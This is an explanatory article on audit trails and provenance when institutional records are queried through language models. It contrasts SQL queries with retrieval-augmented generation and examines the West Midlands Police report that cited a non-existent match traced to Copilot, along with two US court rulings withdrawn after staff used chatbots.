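# Audit trails and accountability when institutional records are accessed through language models

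## Records, structured queries and retrieval by a language model

Courts, hospitals, councils and museums keep records, which serve as evidence of what they did, decided or knew. When the records are in a database, staff have usually searched them with structured queries, which are requests in a formal language such as SQL that specify exactly which entries to return. Some institutions now also let staff type a question in ordinary words. Software retrieves some documents that resemble the question, and a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, uses them to write an answer in prose instead of returning a list of entries.

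An auditor, a judge or a person affected by a decision may later have to check an answer that a language model drew from institutional records. They may want to know which records a figure came from, whether the same search would produce it again, and who else relied on it if it turns out to be wrong. An audit trail is a time-ordered, protected log from which such a reviewer can reconstruct who asked what, what the system used and what it answered.

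### What makes a record trustworthy

The international standard for records management is ISO 15489. Its first part, *Information and documentation — Records management* (International Organization for Standardization, second edition, 2016), defines a record as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, under a legal duty or in the course of business. Managing records then means protecting their authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability over time.

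An authentic record is what it purports to be, which means that the person named as its author wrote or sent it at the stated time. A reliable record gives a full and accurate account of the facts. An authentic record can be unreliable. For example, a daughter may have sent a letter of complaint on 3 March but given the wrong date for her mother's fall. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, and the Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for archives and libraries, adds that any authorised additions must be visible and traceable. A usable record is one that people can find, retrieve, display and interpret.

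*Electronic Records Management* (2009), a rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires US federal agencies to build qualities such as authenticity and reliability into their computer systems. One provision lists audit trails among the controls that keep records complete and unaltered, and another requires them for tracking the use of records. Language models bear mainly on the second purpose, because a model that reads a complaint doesn't change it. The model does produce a new statement for the member of staff who consults it, and that statement is not authentic or reliable merely because the records behind it are.

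### What a structured query guarantees

Consider an invented city that keeps a register of complaints about care homes. Each complaint is one row in a table, with columns for the home's number, the date of the decision and the outcome, and a free-text description. In 2025 the city upheld 37 complaints about one home, number 112. An official who wants the figure writes:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM complaints
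WHERE home_id = 112
  AND outcome = 'upheld'
  AND decided BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

The database returns 37. Anyone can read the criteria in the query, including the official's debatable choice to go by the date of the decision rather than the date the complaint arrived. The result covers every row that meets the criteria. A colleague who doubts the number can replace `COUNT(*)` with `*` to list the 37 complaints.

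Getting 37 again from the same query next year takes more preparation, because registers change. *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025), written for the Research Data Alliance, an organisation that works on the sharing of research data, sets out the requirements. The database has to keep earlier versions of entries, with the time of each change, and store the query and the time at which it ran. The results should come in a fixed order, and the system should compute a checksum, a short value that changes if the result does. A later reviewer can then run the query against the data as they stood on that day and compare checksums. Rauber and Parsons advise restricting such queries to functions that any system will compute identically. Retrieval for a language model typically relies on similarity scores, which they list among the functions to avoid because the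 values can depend on the software and on numerical accuracy.

Database theory adds a formal account of which entries produced a result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates it with a small travel database. Row t1 of the agencies table lists BayTours with the phone number 415-1200, and rows t5 and t6 of the tours table list boat trips that BayTours sells. A query for the names and phone numbers of all agencies with boat trips returns a row for BayTours.

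The *why-provenance* of that row is a collection of sets of entries, each of which is enough to put the row in the result. Here it is {{t1, t5}, {t1, t6}}, the agency's entry together with either boat trip, so BayTours still appears if someone deletes t6. *How-provenance* also records how the entries combined, using a polynomial. Multiplication joins entries that the query used together, and addition separates alternatives, so BayTours gets t1·t5 + t1·t6. Unlike the sets, a polynomial can also show that a query used an entry twice, as t1² does for another query on the same tables. *Where-provenance* identifies the cell from which a value was copied, which for the phone number in the result is row t1, column "phone".

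These accounts depend somewhat on how a person phrased the query. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same rows, but one copies the agency's name from the table of agencies and the other copies it from the table of tours. But the smallest sets of entries sufficient to produce a result are the same for equivalent queries.

A count is harder to trace than a copied phone number, since the number 37 may not appear in any cell of the register. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) extended the algebra to counts and other aggregates. Researchers are still working on queries that set conditions on counts, such as a query for every care home with more than thirty upheld complaints. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) deals with these. In *ProvSQL*, Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) describe an add-on that tracks provenance in the open-source database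 PostgreSQL and takes about two to three times as much computation as the plain query. They found that most of the notable earlier systems they reviewed were unmaintained, hard to deploy or defunct. Software that provides the formal guarantee is therefore available, but an ordinary city office probably does not run it. The office hardly needs it for a simple count, because a second query with the same conditions will list the rows that were counted.

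Writing a structured query takes training and some knowledge of the columns. The query finds only entries whose fields match, so if a clerk typed 121 for 112, the count omits that complaint without warning. Free text is harder to query. The invented register has no column for whether residents had enough to drink, and a search for "water" would miss "dehydrated" and return an entry about a leaking pipe.

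A query does not necessarily leave a trail either. Rauber and Parsons treat the store of past queries as something that an institution has to provide. Without one, the official's figure of 37 may survive only in the memo that quotes it. An unlogged SQL query is then not much easier to audit than an unlogged chatbot conversation, although a competent colleague can write the query again.

### How a retrieval system produces an answer

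The usual way to connect a language model to a collection of documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first cuts the documents into chunks, short pieces that the system will store and fetch. For the file-search tool in its Assistants interface, OpenAI documented a default chunk size of 800 tokens (words or parts of words), with an overlap of 400 tokens so that a sentence cut off at one boundary may appear whole in the neighbouring chunk. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The chunks and embeddings together make up the index, a copy of the collection that does not reflect changes to the original until somebody updates it.

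The same embedding model also turns each question into a list of numbers. The software scores each chunk by comparing its embedding with the question's, in many systems by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It then takes the k highest-scoring chunks, where k is set by the operator. OpenAI's tool passed at most 20 chunks to the model by default. It also rewrote the question, split complicated questions into several searches, searched by keyword as well as by meaning, and reranked the results before passing them to the model.

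This is a ranking, whereas a structured query, such as one in SQL, returns only the rows that meet its criteria and may return none. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, ranking a non-empty collection always produces a top result, even if nothing in the collection is relevant to the question.

The language model receives the k chunks with the question and instructions, and writes its answer token by token. The answer may include citations, usually a title or a link for each chunk. A citation can point to a passage that supports a sentence but did not influence the model when it wrote that sentence.

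### Ten complaints out of 37

Suppose the invented city loads its register into such a system, with one complaint per chunk and k set to 10. The system answers from the city's own records, not from the web or what the model retained from training. The official types, "How many complaints about care home 112 did the city uphold in 2025?"

The model receives ten chunks. If all ten are upheld complaints from 2025 about the right home, it has 10 of the 37, or 27%. If three concern a different home or a complaint that the city dismissed, it has seven, or 19%. In the first case, the model may well write that there were ten upheld complaints and link to each one. Every link opens a genuine complaint of the right kind, so an official who checks all ten finds nothing wrong. The error is the omission of the other 27 complaints, and the answer may give no sign that they exist.

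If m entries match the question, each in its own chunk, and the system makes one search for k chunks, at most k/m of the matching entries can reach the model (or all of them, when k is larger than m). A better language model does not raise this limit, because the limit is on what the model receives. With the city's 37 matching entries, retrieving 20 chunks would supply at most 54% of them. The city could set k to 37, but it would know that 37 is enough only if it already knew the answer.

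A system can get round the limit if a chunk holds several complaints or if it searches more than once. One chunk is enough if the city's annual report states the total. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the exact answer to a "find all" question as the union of what every chunk in the collection contributes. It argues that a fixed k leads to systematic undercounting, because the writing step cannot restore what the search left out. The system it proposes filters the whole collection in rounds and keeps the chunks it has set aside so that it can return to them. This system recovered up to five times as much of the relevant evidence as strong existing systems, some of which already searched repeatedly. An up-to-date agent, a model that uses earlier results to launch further searches, might find all 37 complaints, but the official would still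 need a log of the searches to know that it had.

Raising k, the number of chunks retrieved, can make answers worse. In the experiments of *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), going from two chunks to five raised the rate at which the search found the right passage from 0.726 to 0.834, but answer quality peaked at three chunks and then fell. Models also count less reliably than they look things up. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that, with 128,000 tokens of context, its best model scored 92.3% on questions about single documents and 75.5% on questions that required counting or comparing across documents. Questions of the second kind are common in offices, such as the paper's example of how many contracts expire this quarter.

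The lowest scores come from Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They wrote more than 13,000 questions that involve counting and ranking across some 2,000 CVs, and 42.6% of the questions needed more than 20 documents. The best existing RAG method reached an F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, of 1.51. Their own system reached 6.63. They ran it on Qwen2.5-14B, a small model by current standards, so these figures don't measure what today's systems can do. Their diagnosis is more relevant today than the scores. Cutting documents at fixed lengths can separate a paper's year from its citation count, and in a complaints file it could separate "upheld" from the number of the home. They used conventional software tools to do the counting. Another remedy is to have the model write the SQL query and let the database count.

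### Why institutions want such systems anyway

A prototype for the Getty Provenance Index shows why retrieval by a language model is attractive. The index holds more than 12 million art-market records, and "provenance" here means the ownership history of a work of art. Researchers use its data on German auction sales to trace works that the Nazis looted, especially from Jewish families. The catalogue entries are terse and inconsistent. Canvas appears as both "Lwd." and "Leinw.", and dimensions are written as "44 × 35 cm" in some entries and "24.5:34.5 cm" in others. Searches of such databases often require specific details of the object, which a researcher with only a vague description of a lost picture may not have.

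In *Retrieval-augmented generation for natural language art provenance searches*, Henrickson, Atwell and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system over a sample of these sales records. They added the artist, sale date and auction house to the text of each entry and computed embeddings of 3,072 numbers. For each question, the system fetched the 100 closest entries. OpenAI's GPT-4o then summarised them, explained why it had kept or dropped entries, and linked to the scanned catalogues.

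The first test used 10,000 records and 20 questions. The researchers translated each question into SQL and used the results to determine which entries the system should have retrieved. On the eight specific questions, such as whether the auction house Fischer sold paintings by Otto Dix in 1939, the system retrieved on average 85.2% of the expected entries. On seven vague ones, it retrieved 64.3%. The second figure is less reliable because SQL could only approximate a vague question with keywords. For example, the query for pictures with "family, children or women" searched for the German words *Familie*, *Kind* and *Frau*, so it would have missed an entry that mentioned only a *Säugling* (infant).

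In a second stage, the researchers indexed 100,000 records and ran 100 questions through four configurations. A reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved entries, improved the results overall. Filters on fields such as the auction house made the results more precise but excluded some relevant entries. As expected, recall fell in the configurations that kept only the best ten entries.

The prototype handled some queries that a keyword search would struggle with. A question in English about charcoal drawings by Max Liebermann returned entries that described the medium in several different German phrases, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. But a request for works *other than* paintings with Venetian motifs returned an oil painting on cardboard. One condition in SQL would prevent this mistake if the field for the object type were filled in. Shir Kochavi, a provenance researcher who gave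 feedback on the prototype, stressed that slow searches can postpone restitution and distress survivors and families.

Henrickson and colleagues present the system as a source of candidates for an expert to verify, used alongside the existing search portal. This is a sensible use, because a researcher who knows that the shortlist is incomplete can keep searching. An official who wants the number of upheld complaints, however, needs all of them. Henrickson and colleagues could quantify the missing entries only because they could still run structured queries on the same data. An institution that replaced its old search interface entirely would lose a ready way to make that check.

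### Provenance, reproducibility and correction

The provenance of an institution's answer is the documented chain from that answer back to the records and steps that produced it. For the SQL count, the chain consists of the query and the 37 rows. For the model's answer of "ten", it would have to include the chunks the system fetched, which of them influenced the model, and enough detail about the search to show that it could have missed records.

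A result is reproducible if putting the same question to the same snapshot gives the same answer. A snapshot is the state of the collection, index, model and settings at one moment. A versioned table and a stored query are almost enough to reproduce the SQL count. A RAG system has more parts to preserve, and the model may belong to a supplier who can change or withdraw it.

For accountability, a correction is complete only once it has reached everyone who relied on the error, so correcting the register may not be enough. Suppose that in 2026 the city overturns one of the 37 decisions on appeal and changes the outcome in the table. The official's query now returns 36, and if the city stored its queries, staff can rerun them to see which earlier results have changed. But the RAG index may still contain the old chunk, and the officials who received a prose answer in March may have passed on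 its figure, with no stored query to identify them.

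## A police report with a football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, gave the city council's safety advisers a written report that mentioned a football match between West Ham United and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The match never took place. The force eventually traced the sentence to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that somebody had used as a search tool. The model in the complaints register example answered from an institution's own records, whereas this user wanted outside information. The answer became part of the force's records only when an officer put it in a report. Senior officers then had to explain where it came from, and the correct explanation reached Parliament 80 days after the report.

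### The advice to exclude the visiting fans

Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. In Britain, the local council issues safety certificates for sports grounds. A safety advisory group, made up of the council, the police and other bodies, advises it on the conditions. The police were the main influence on this group's advice, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs.

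The force at first planned for visiting supporters to attend, but changed its position after looking into the serious disorder around a match between Ajax and Maccabi Tel Aviv in Amsterdam in November 2024. On 1 October 2025 the force discussed that match with Dutch police commanders in a video call. On 7 October the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics, briefed the advisory group orally. The group's chair then asked for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander, who sets the strategy, supplied one in a letter of 10 October. After a further oral briefing on 16 October, the group advised that Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters should get no tickets.

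The Prime Minister publicly called this the wrong decision. The group arranged to meet again on 24 October, and its chair asked the police to put their information in writing, because the group would rely on it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander's report contained much more material than the oral briefings. One sentence listed Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent UK match as a Europa Conference League game against West Ham on 9 November 2023. The exclusion stood, and Aston Villa played the November match without visiting fans in the ground.

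### Three explanations for one sentence

On 1 December 2025 the committee asked Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, about the reference to the West Ham match. He attributed it to "social media scraping", the bulk copying of posts, and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he returned with a note on the subject, told the MPs that his force did not use AI, and attributed the reference to a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to the committee to correct himself. The reference had come from Copilot, and he had learned this while the force was answering questions from the police inspectorate.

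The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing, although others in the force knew by then. The MPs still criticised his lack of curiosity, since they had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier. They had also seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that neither Guildford nor his assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, initially knew of it.

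An audit trail is meant for this situation. Guildford needed to know where a single sentence had come from, and he had to rely on what his staff told him. He could easily have tested his second explanation, an ordinary Google search, because such a search leads to web pages and he could have asked to see the one that listed the match.

Some record of the Copilot search may have existed, because the committee refers to confidential evidence about a query. If so, it did not reach the chief constable in time for either hearing. The published findings don't include the user's question or Copilot's full answer, so it is unclear whether the user asked neutrally for Maccabi Tel Aviv's last match in Britain or named West Ham, and whether the answer came with a link that anyone could have opened.

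### Eight inaccuracies

The most detailed account of the report's errors comes from *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the Home Secretary dated 14 January. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, described his views as preliminary. His team had obtained about 200 documents from the force, the council, national policing bodies and the Dutch police. It had also held 20 interviews, including with Guildford and the Dutch commanders, and reviewed recordings and papers from four of the force's planning meetings and two advisory group meetings.

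The recordings allowed the inspectors to compare what officers had said with what they had written. Cooke found the silver commander's briefing of 7 October materially accurate, although another officer gave a wrong figure for burnt Palestinian flags. The errors in the gold commander's letter did not appear in the briefing of 16 October, but the written report of 24 October repeated them and added others. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in that report, all about Amsterdam except the West Ham match.

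| Statement in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi Tel Aviv last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match. An interviewee attributed the statement to a Copilot search. |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The force had merged several sources and presented the result as fact. |
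| On the day before the match, 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals. There was no significant disorder outside the city centre, and most Muslim neighbourhoods lie outside it. |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police reported one flag pulled down. Official reports record three incidents involving flags. |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports contain one account of an assault on one driver. |
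| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi Tel Aviv supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss. |

Cooke traced only the West Ham match to AI. An interviewee from the force told the inspectors that it came from Copilot and called it a hallucination, the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact. Guildford had told them that the force used no AI in preparing the report, so the inspectors had two contradictory accounts until he corrected his.

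At least one of the other errors may have begun as a misunderstanding between people. The Dutch commanders recalled mentioning 5,000 officers in the October call, but when talking about a match that Israel's national team played in Paris. The force's records of the call gave about 2,000 for Amsterdam, and the gold commander used that number in his letter. Two weeks later the force gave the advisory group a figure of 5,000 for the same operation. Guildford later called this figure a "professional assumption". The claim about the river is harder to excuse, because the force had already assessed official Dutch reports that contained the correct version.

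In February the Home Affairs Committee attributed more of the errors to AI, after seeing confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers later repeated these claims to the advisory group and to the MPs. According to the committee, some of them were already in the letter of 10 October, in which the gold commander wrote that the disorder was well organised and directed at Muslim communities. The committee did not specify which claims came from Copilot. Readers of the published evidence therefore cannot tell which false statements about Amsterdam a model generated, which an officer misheard and which somebody exaggerated while drafting.

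### Where the provenance broke

The earliest gap, which has nothing to do with AI, is in the record of the video call with the Dutch police. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who attended for West Midlands took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. The inspectors read the email, but other documents and interviewees gave differing accounts, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how the officer had understood it. In records management terms, the email may well be authentic, since the officer did write it, but nobody can now check its reliability against the notes.

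The loss matters because the force relied heavily on one remark from that call, that the Dutch police would never want Maccabi Tel Aviv to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed the remark to the Home Affairs Committee but explained that they had meant the confrontation between the fans and local people, not the fans' behaviour alone. A summary can be accurate word for word and still omit such a qualification.

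A second break occurred inside the force. Some of the material in the report of 24 October had not gone through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the officer who commanded the intelligence side of the operation took no part in preparing it. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. If the Copilot answer was among the material that bypassed the intelligence structure, as seems likely, it missed the stage at which a specialist might have asked for its source. In the finished report it appeared as a factual sentence alongside others that officers had taken from Dutch documents and conversations.

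Cooke also criticised the force's wider record keeping. For several key documents, the inspectors received no evidence that officers had made notes at the time. The officers had written their records long afterwards. A log of Copilot searches would have filled only one of these gaps.

The errors then spread beyond the advisory group to the council, the public and Parliament. One officer told the inspectors that the force had drawn its main media messages from the report. On 21 November O'Hara wrote to the committee that between 500 and 600 fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities. Ten days later Guildford told the MPs that he had no concerns about his officer's account of the Dutch call.

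The correction began outside the force, when *The Sunday Times* put parts of the leaked report to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them. Cooke pointed out that the silver commander had summarised information from several sources, and only some of it came from the call with the Dutch. Their denial could show that a statement had not come from them, but not that it was false, so the inspectors still had to check each statement separately.

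The report is also a genuine record of what the police told the council. If either body later loads its files into a retrieval system, the system could answer a question about Maccabi Tel Aviv's matches in Britain with the West Ham sentence and a working link to an authentic police document.

### How much the AI search explains

Cooke mainly blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits existing beliefs, and the committee agreed. He noted that the force apparently consulted only the Dutch police, although Maccabi Tel Aviv had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. A speaker in the House of Commons that day said the club's matches in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark had gone more peacefully, according to the transcript republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026). Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part in the recommendation.

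The pattern of errors fits his explanation. All seven inaccuracies about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the visiting fans' part in it, look worse. The sentence about West Ham gave only an opponent, a competition and a date, so on its face it did not. It was the most conspicuous error in the report but probably one of the least important to the argument for excluding the fans. However, somebody who put leading questions to a chatbot and copied the answers could have produced the same one-sided pattern. The prompts would help to show which happened.

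The false match cannot explain the original advice either. It first appeared in writing eight days after the advisory group had decided, and Cooke found that the errors new to the report of 24 October were absent from the oral briefings. But some of the claims about Amsterdam that the committee linked to AI had reached the group's chair before the decision, in the letter of 10 October. The officers did not repeat the letter's errors aloud on 16 October, but Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. AI-generated information may therefore have influenced the first decision to some extent, and the group certainly had false AI-generated information when it reconsidered.

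The group might well have excluded the fans anyway. The force had real intelligence that some people in Birmingham were talking of arming themselves, and Cooke accepted that it had correctly recognised a high-risk match. The Home Affairs Committee added that disorder among Legia Warsaw's supporters in 2023 had badly affected the force, and the committee could not rule out political pressure. Copilot did not cause an officer to discard his notes or lead the commanders to leave out their intelligence specialist. It supplied false information to people who were already inclined to believe the worst about the visiting fans and who failed to check it, although a list of past fixtures would have shown that the West Ham match never took place.

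### Investigations and new rules

Guildford had retired by the time the committee reported in February 2026. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) had opened an investigation in January, and its update of 26 August announced no outcome. By then it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. It was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct, and had notified all five. The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The allegations against Guildford and the senior officer concern their scrutiny of the report, so the investigation also covers the people who should have caught the errors. The IOPC stressed that the notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

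The inspectorate published its final report on 4 September 2026, and Hammond (2026) covered it for the trade press the same day in *HMICFRS demands review into public safety at events over 'insufficient' frameworks*. Most of the report concerns the safety of public events. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) covers its recommendations on AI. The inspectorate wants the College of Policing, the professional body for England and Wales, to extend its guidance on intelligence to cover AI, and chief constables to set up strong quality checks on any intelligence product or risk assessment produced with the help of AI. It also wants new guidance telling members of advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output.

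Police Professional reports that West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. The ban may have less effect than it appears to, because the Copilot search was already unauthorised. A duty to declare AI use has a similar weakness, since Guildford could not have declared a search he did not know about. Checking every factual claim before the force sent out the report would have caught the West Ham match, whether it came from Copilot, Google or an officer's memory.

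## Two US court orders withdrawn after staff used chatbots

On 23 July 2025, two US federal judges in unrelated cases each removed one of their rulings from the public record because it contained invented material. In October, after a senator wrote to them, both confirmed that a member of staff had used a chatbot. A federal court keeps the filings and orders in a case on a docket, a dated and numbered list with the documents attached. Lawyers, reporters and appeal judges check the docket to find out what a court decided, so how a judge corrects an order there affects even people who never saw the error.

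### The Mississippi order

Henry Wingate, a judge in the Southern District of Mississippi, was hearing a challenge to House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July he granted a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law until the court could consider the matter more fully. Both sides noticed serious factual errors in the order, Magnolia Tribune reported. On 22 July the state attorney general's office filed a motion to clarify the order, and the plaintiffs did not oppose it.

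ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* describes the state's objections to the order. The order referred to parties and allegations that were not in the lawsuit, nonexistent declarations by four people, and wording that was not in the law. It described the effects of closing DEI offices at three universities, which the complaint had not alleged. It also said, without support in the complaint or the evidence, that faculty at Jackson State University had been told not to discuss gender theory.

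The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, later examined the order in more detail. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association. It attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory". It also listed two officials as defendants although nobody had sued them in those roles, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. The order also cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, as a decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court.

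In a letter of 21 October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, "to synthesize publicly available information on the docket". The resulting early draft went onto the docket by mistake before the usual review.

### The New Jersey opinion

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. On 22 July the company's lawyers, who had asked for the dismissal, sent him a list of errors, which Grassley (2025) summarised in a letter to the judge. The opinion contained quotations that do not appear in the decisions it cited. It also said that other courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them, a serious mistake in a ruling on such a motion. It quoted two supposed public statements by the defendants that were missing from the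 cited sources, including one defendant's claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".

Neals (2025) blamed a law school intern, who had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. He too described the opinion as an early draft that had not been reviewed.

### What the models were given

According to the judges, the clerk in Mississippi used a model to summarise the court's own records, and the intern in New Jersey used one for legal research. A summary of the court's records should be easier to check. A complaint lists the plaintiffs at the top, so a clerk could have compared the names in a few minutes using only the docket. Checking a quotation from another court's decision requires finding that decision, usually in a legal database.

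Although the staff used the chatbots for different tasks, both rulings contained errors of law and fact. The Mississippi order contained an invented case and invented facts, and the New Jersey opinion contained bad law and invented statements by the defendants. Grassley had asked both judges for the cause of each error, but they gave only a general account of a draft that had not been reviewed. Wingate did not say whether the clerk had given Perplexity the filings or left it to search the web for information about the case. If the model had the complaint and still added 11 plaintiffs, it failed to summarise the complaint correctly. Otherwise, the clerk was relying on a search that had missed the most important document. Neals also did not say whether ChatGPT had searched the web or answered from memory. Neither judge mentioned a saved prompt or answer that could settle these questions.

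### Who found the errors

In both cases, the losing side complained about the errors. The errors stood for two days in Mississippi and 22 in New Jersey, where CorMedix's lawyer told the court that the company was not asking it to reconsider the ruling, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

Both defendants could afford good lawyers. In a speech the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley feared that the truth might never have emerged if the same thing had happened to a litigant who was poor or had no lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check every adverse ruling for invented material, since this costs less than an appeal. That is sound advice for a company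 with a law firm, but it makes the losing party responsible for checking the court's work.

A litigant who finds an error also has little power to learn how it arose. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, pointed out in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* that nobody can compel a judge to explain. But lawyers who file invented citations have to answer to the court. Grassley noted that a magistrate judge in one of Wingate's cases had recently ordered a lawyer to account for such errors under oath.

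### Removing the original

Wingate granted the state's motion on 23 July and replaced the order. The new version was stamped as filed on 20 July, but its signature was dated 22 July. On 28 July the state asked him to explain the errors and restore the original to the docket alongside the replacement. It argued that news reports had already quoted the erroneous passages, and that the confusion was hard to clear up with the original no longer on the docket. States Newsroom reported that the state also wanted a complete record "for the benefit of the Fifth Circuit's appellate review".

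Wingate refused on 1 August. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he attributed the problems to clerical errors and relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court correct clerical mistakes and oversights. That description understated the problem, because the order had relied on sworn statements from people who may not exist. He later explained that by clerical errors he had meant a failure to check information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the outcome.

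On 6 October, Charles Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Wingate why he had removed the original, whether he would put it back "to preserve a transparent history", and why the replacement had no "CORRECTED" notice at the top (Grassley, 2025). He asked Neals the same questions. The committee's press release, *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, also includes a call for both judges to restore the originals.

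Neither judge agreed to put his withdrawn order back on the docket. Wingate refused explicitly and wrote that the clerk's office would keep a copy under the record retention rules. Neals did not say directly whether he would restore his, but he defended the removal and added that nobody would use or keep the draft for any purpose beyond those rules. A copy of each ruling still reached the docket because the lawyers who complained had attached it as an exhibit. Wingate pointed this out, but a reader would have to know which of the later filings to open.

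### The case for removal and the case against

Both judges said the rulings were removed because someone, especially a person without a lawyer, might mistake a withdrawn ruling for a valid one and cite it. The risk is real because a reader who arrives from a search engine may see only the ruling, which has a judge's name and a case number and looks like any other.

But removing the original order also deprives other people of a record they need. A lawyer who opens the docket to check a quotation in a July 2025 news report will find an order that does not contain it, and may conclude that the reporter made it up. The date stamped on the replacement also undermines its authenticity as a record, because the replacement text did not exist on that day.

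Both courts disclosed that they had removed an order, but not what had changed. Wingate's staff noted on the docket that the court had removed and replaced the order, and Neals's docket shows the withdrawal. Grassley wrongly complained that Neals's second opinion, issued on 19 August, did not mention the first. Neals quoted a footnote from the second opinion acknowledging that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote does not describe the errors or mention ChatGPT.

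Correcting a record while leaving the error visible would mean keeping the original, marking every page as withdrawn, and linking it to a dated replacement that lists the changes. The state asked for roughly this when it sought to have the first order restored to the docket as a superseded order. A clear mark would address most of the judges' concern that people might cite a withdrawn order by mistake. It would protect human readers better than software, because a retrieval system may store a passage and its warning in separate chunks. That risk is a reason to put the warning on every page, but it does not require deleting the evidence of what the court first ordered.

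### The appeal

In August 2025 Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which was to last until the final ruling, and the state appealed. At the appeal hearing on 31 August 2026, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether the court could be confident that the false names and statements "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning" (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026). Rob McDuff, for the plaintiffs, conceded that the matter was serious but replied that AI had not told Wingate to grant the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). Assessing either position requires reading the order Wingate first signed.

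On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Smith wrote that the court was "lucky" to have the original order, which it could read only because the state had attached a copy to a motion. The state's argument about appellate review, which Wingate had rejected 15 months earlier, turned out to be correct.

The court also found that the corrected order still cited the *Cousins* case. Robinson notes that the news site Mississippi Today had questioned this citation in July 2025. Wingate had signed the corrected order on the day the state filed its first motion, and the *ABA Journal*'s account of the state's complaints does not include *Cousins*. His chambers may therefore have corrected only the errors the state had listed. The remaining citation also weakens his claim that the mistakes did not affect the legal reasoning, although it doesn't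 show that the case affected the result.

AI was only part of the reason for the outcome. Smith's opinion, which one colleague joined in full, also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the paragraph that cancelled the injunction and reassigned the case. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The plaintiffs still had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and the blocked parts of the law could not take effect during that time, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026).

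### New rules in chambers and in the courts

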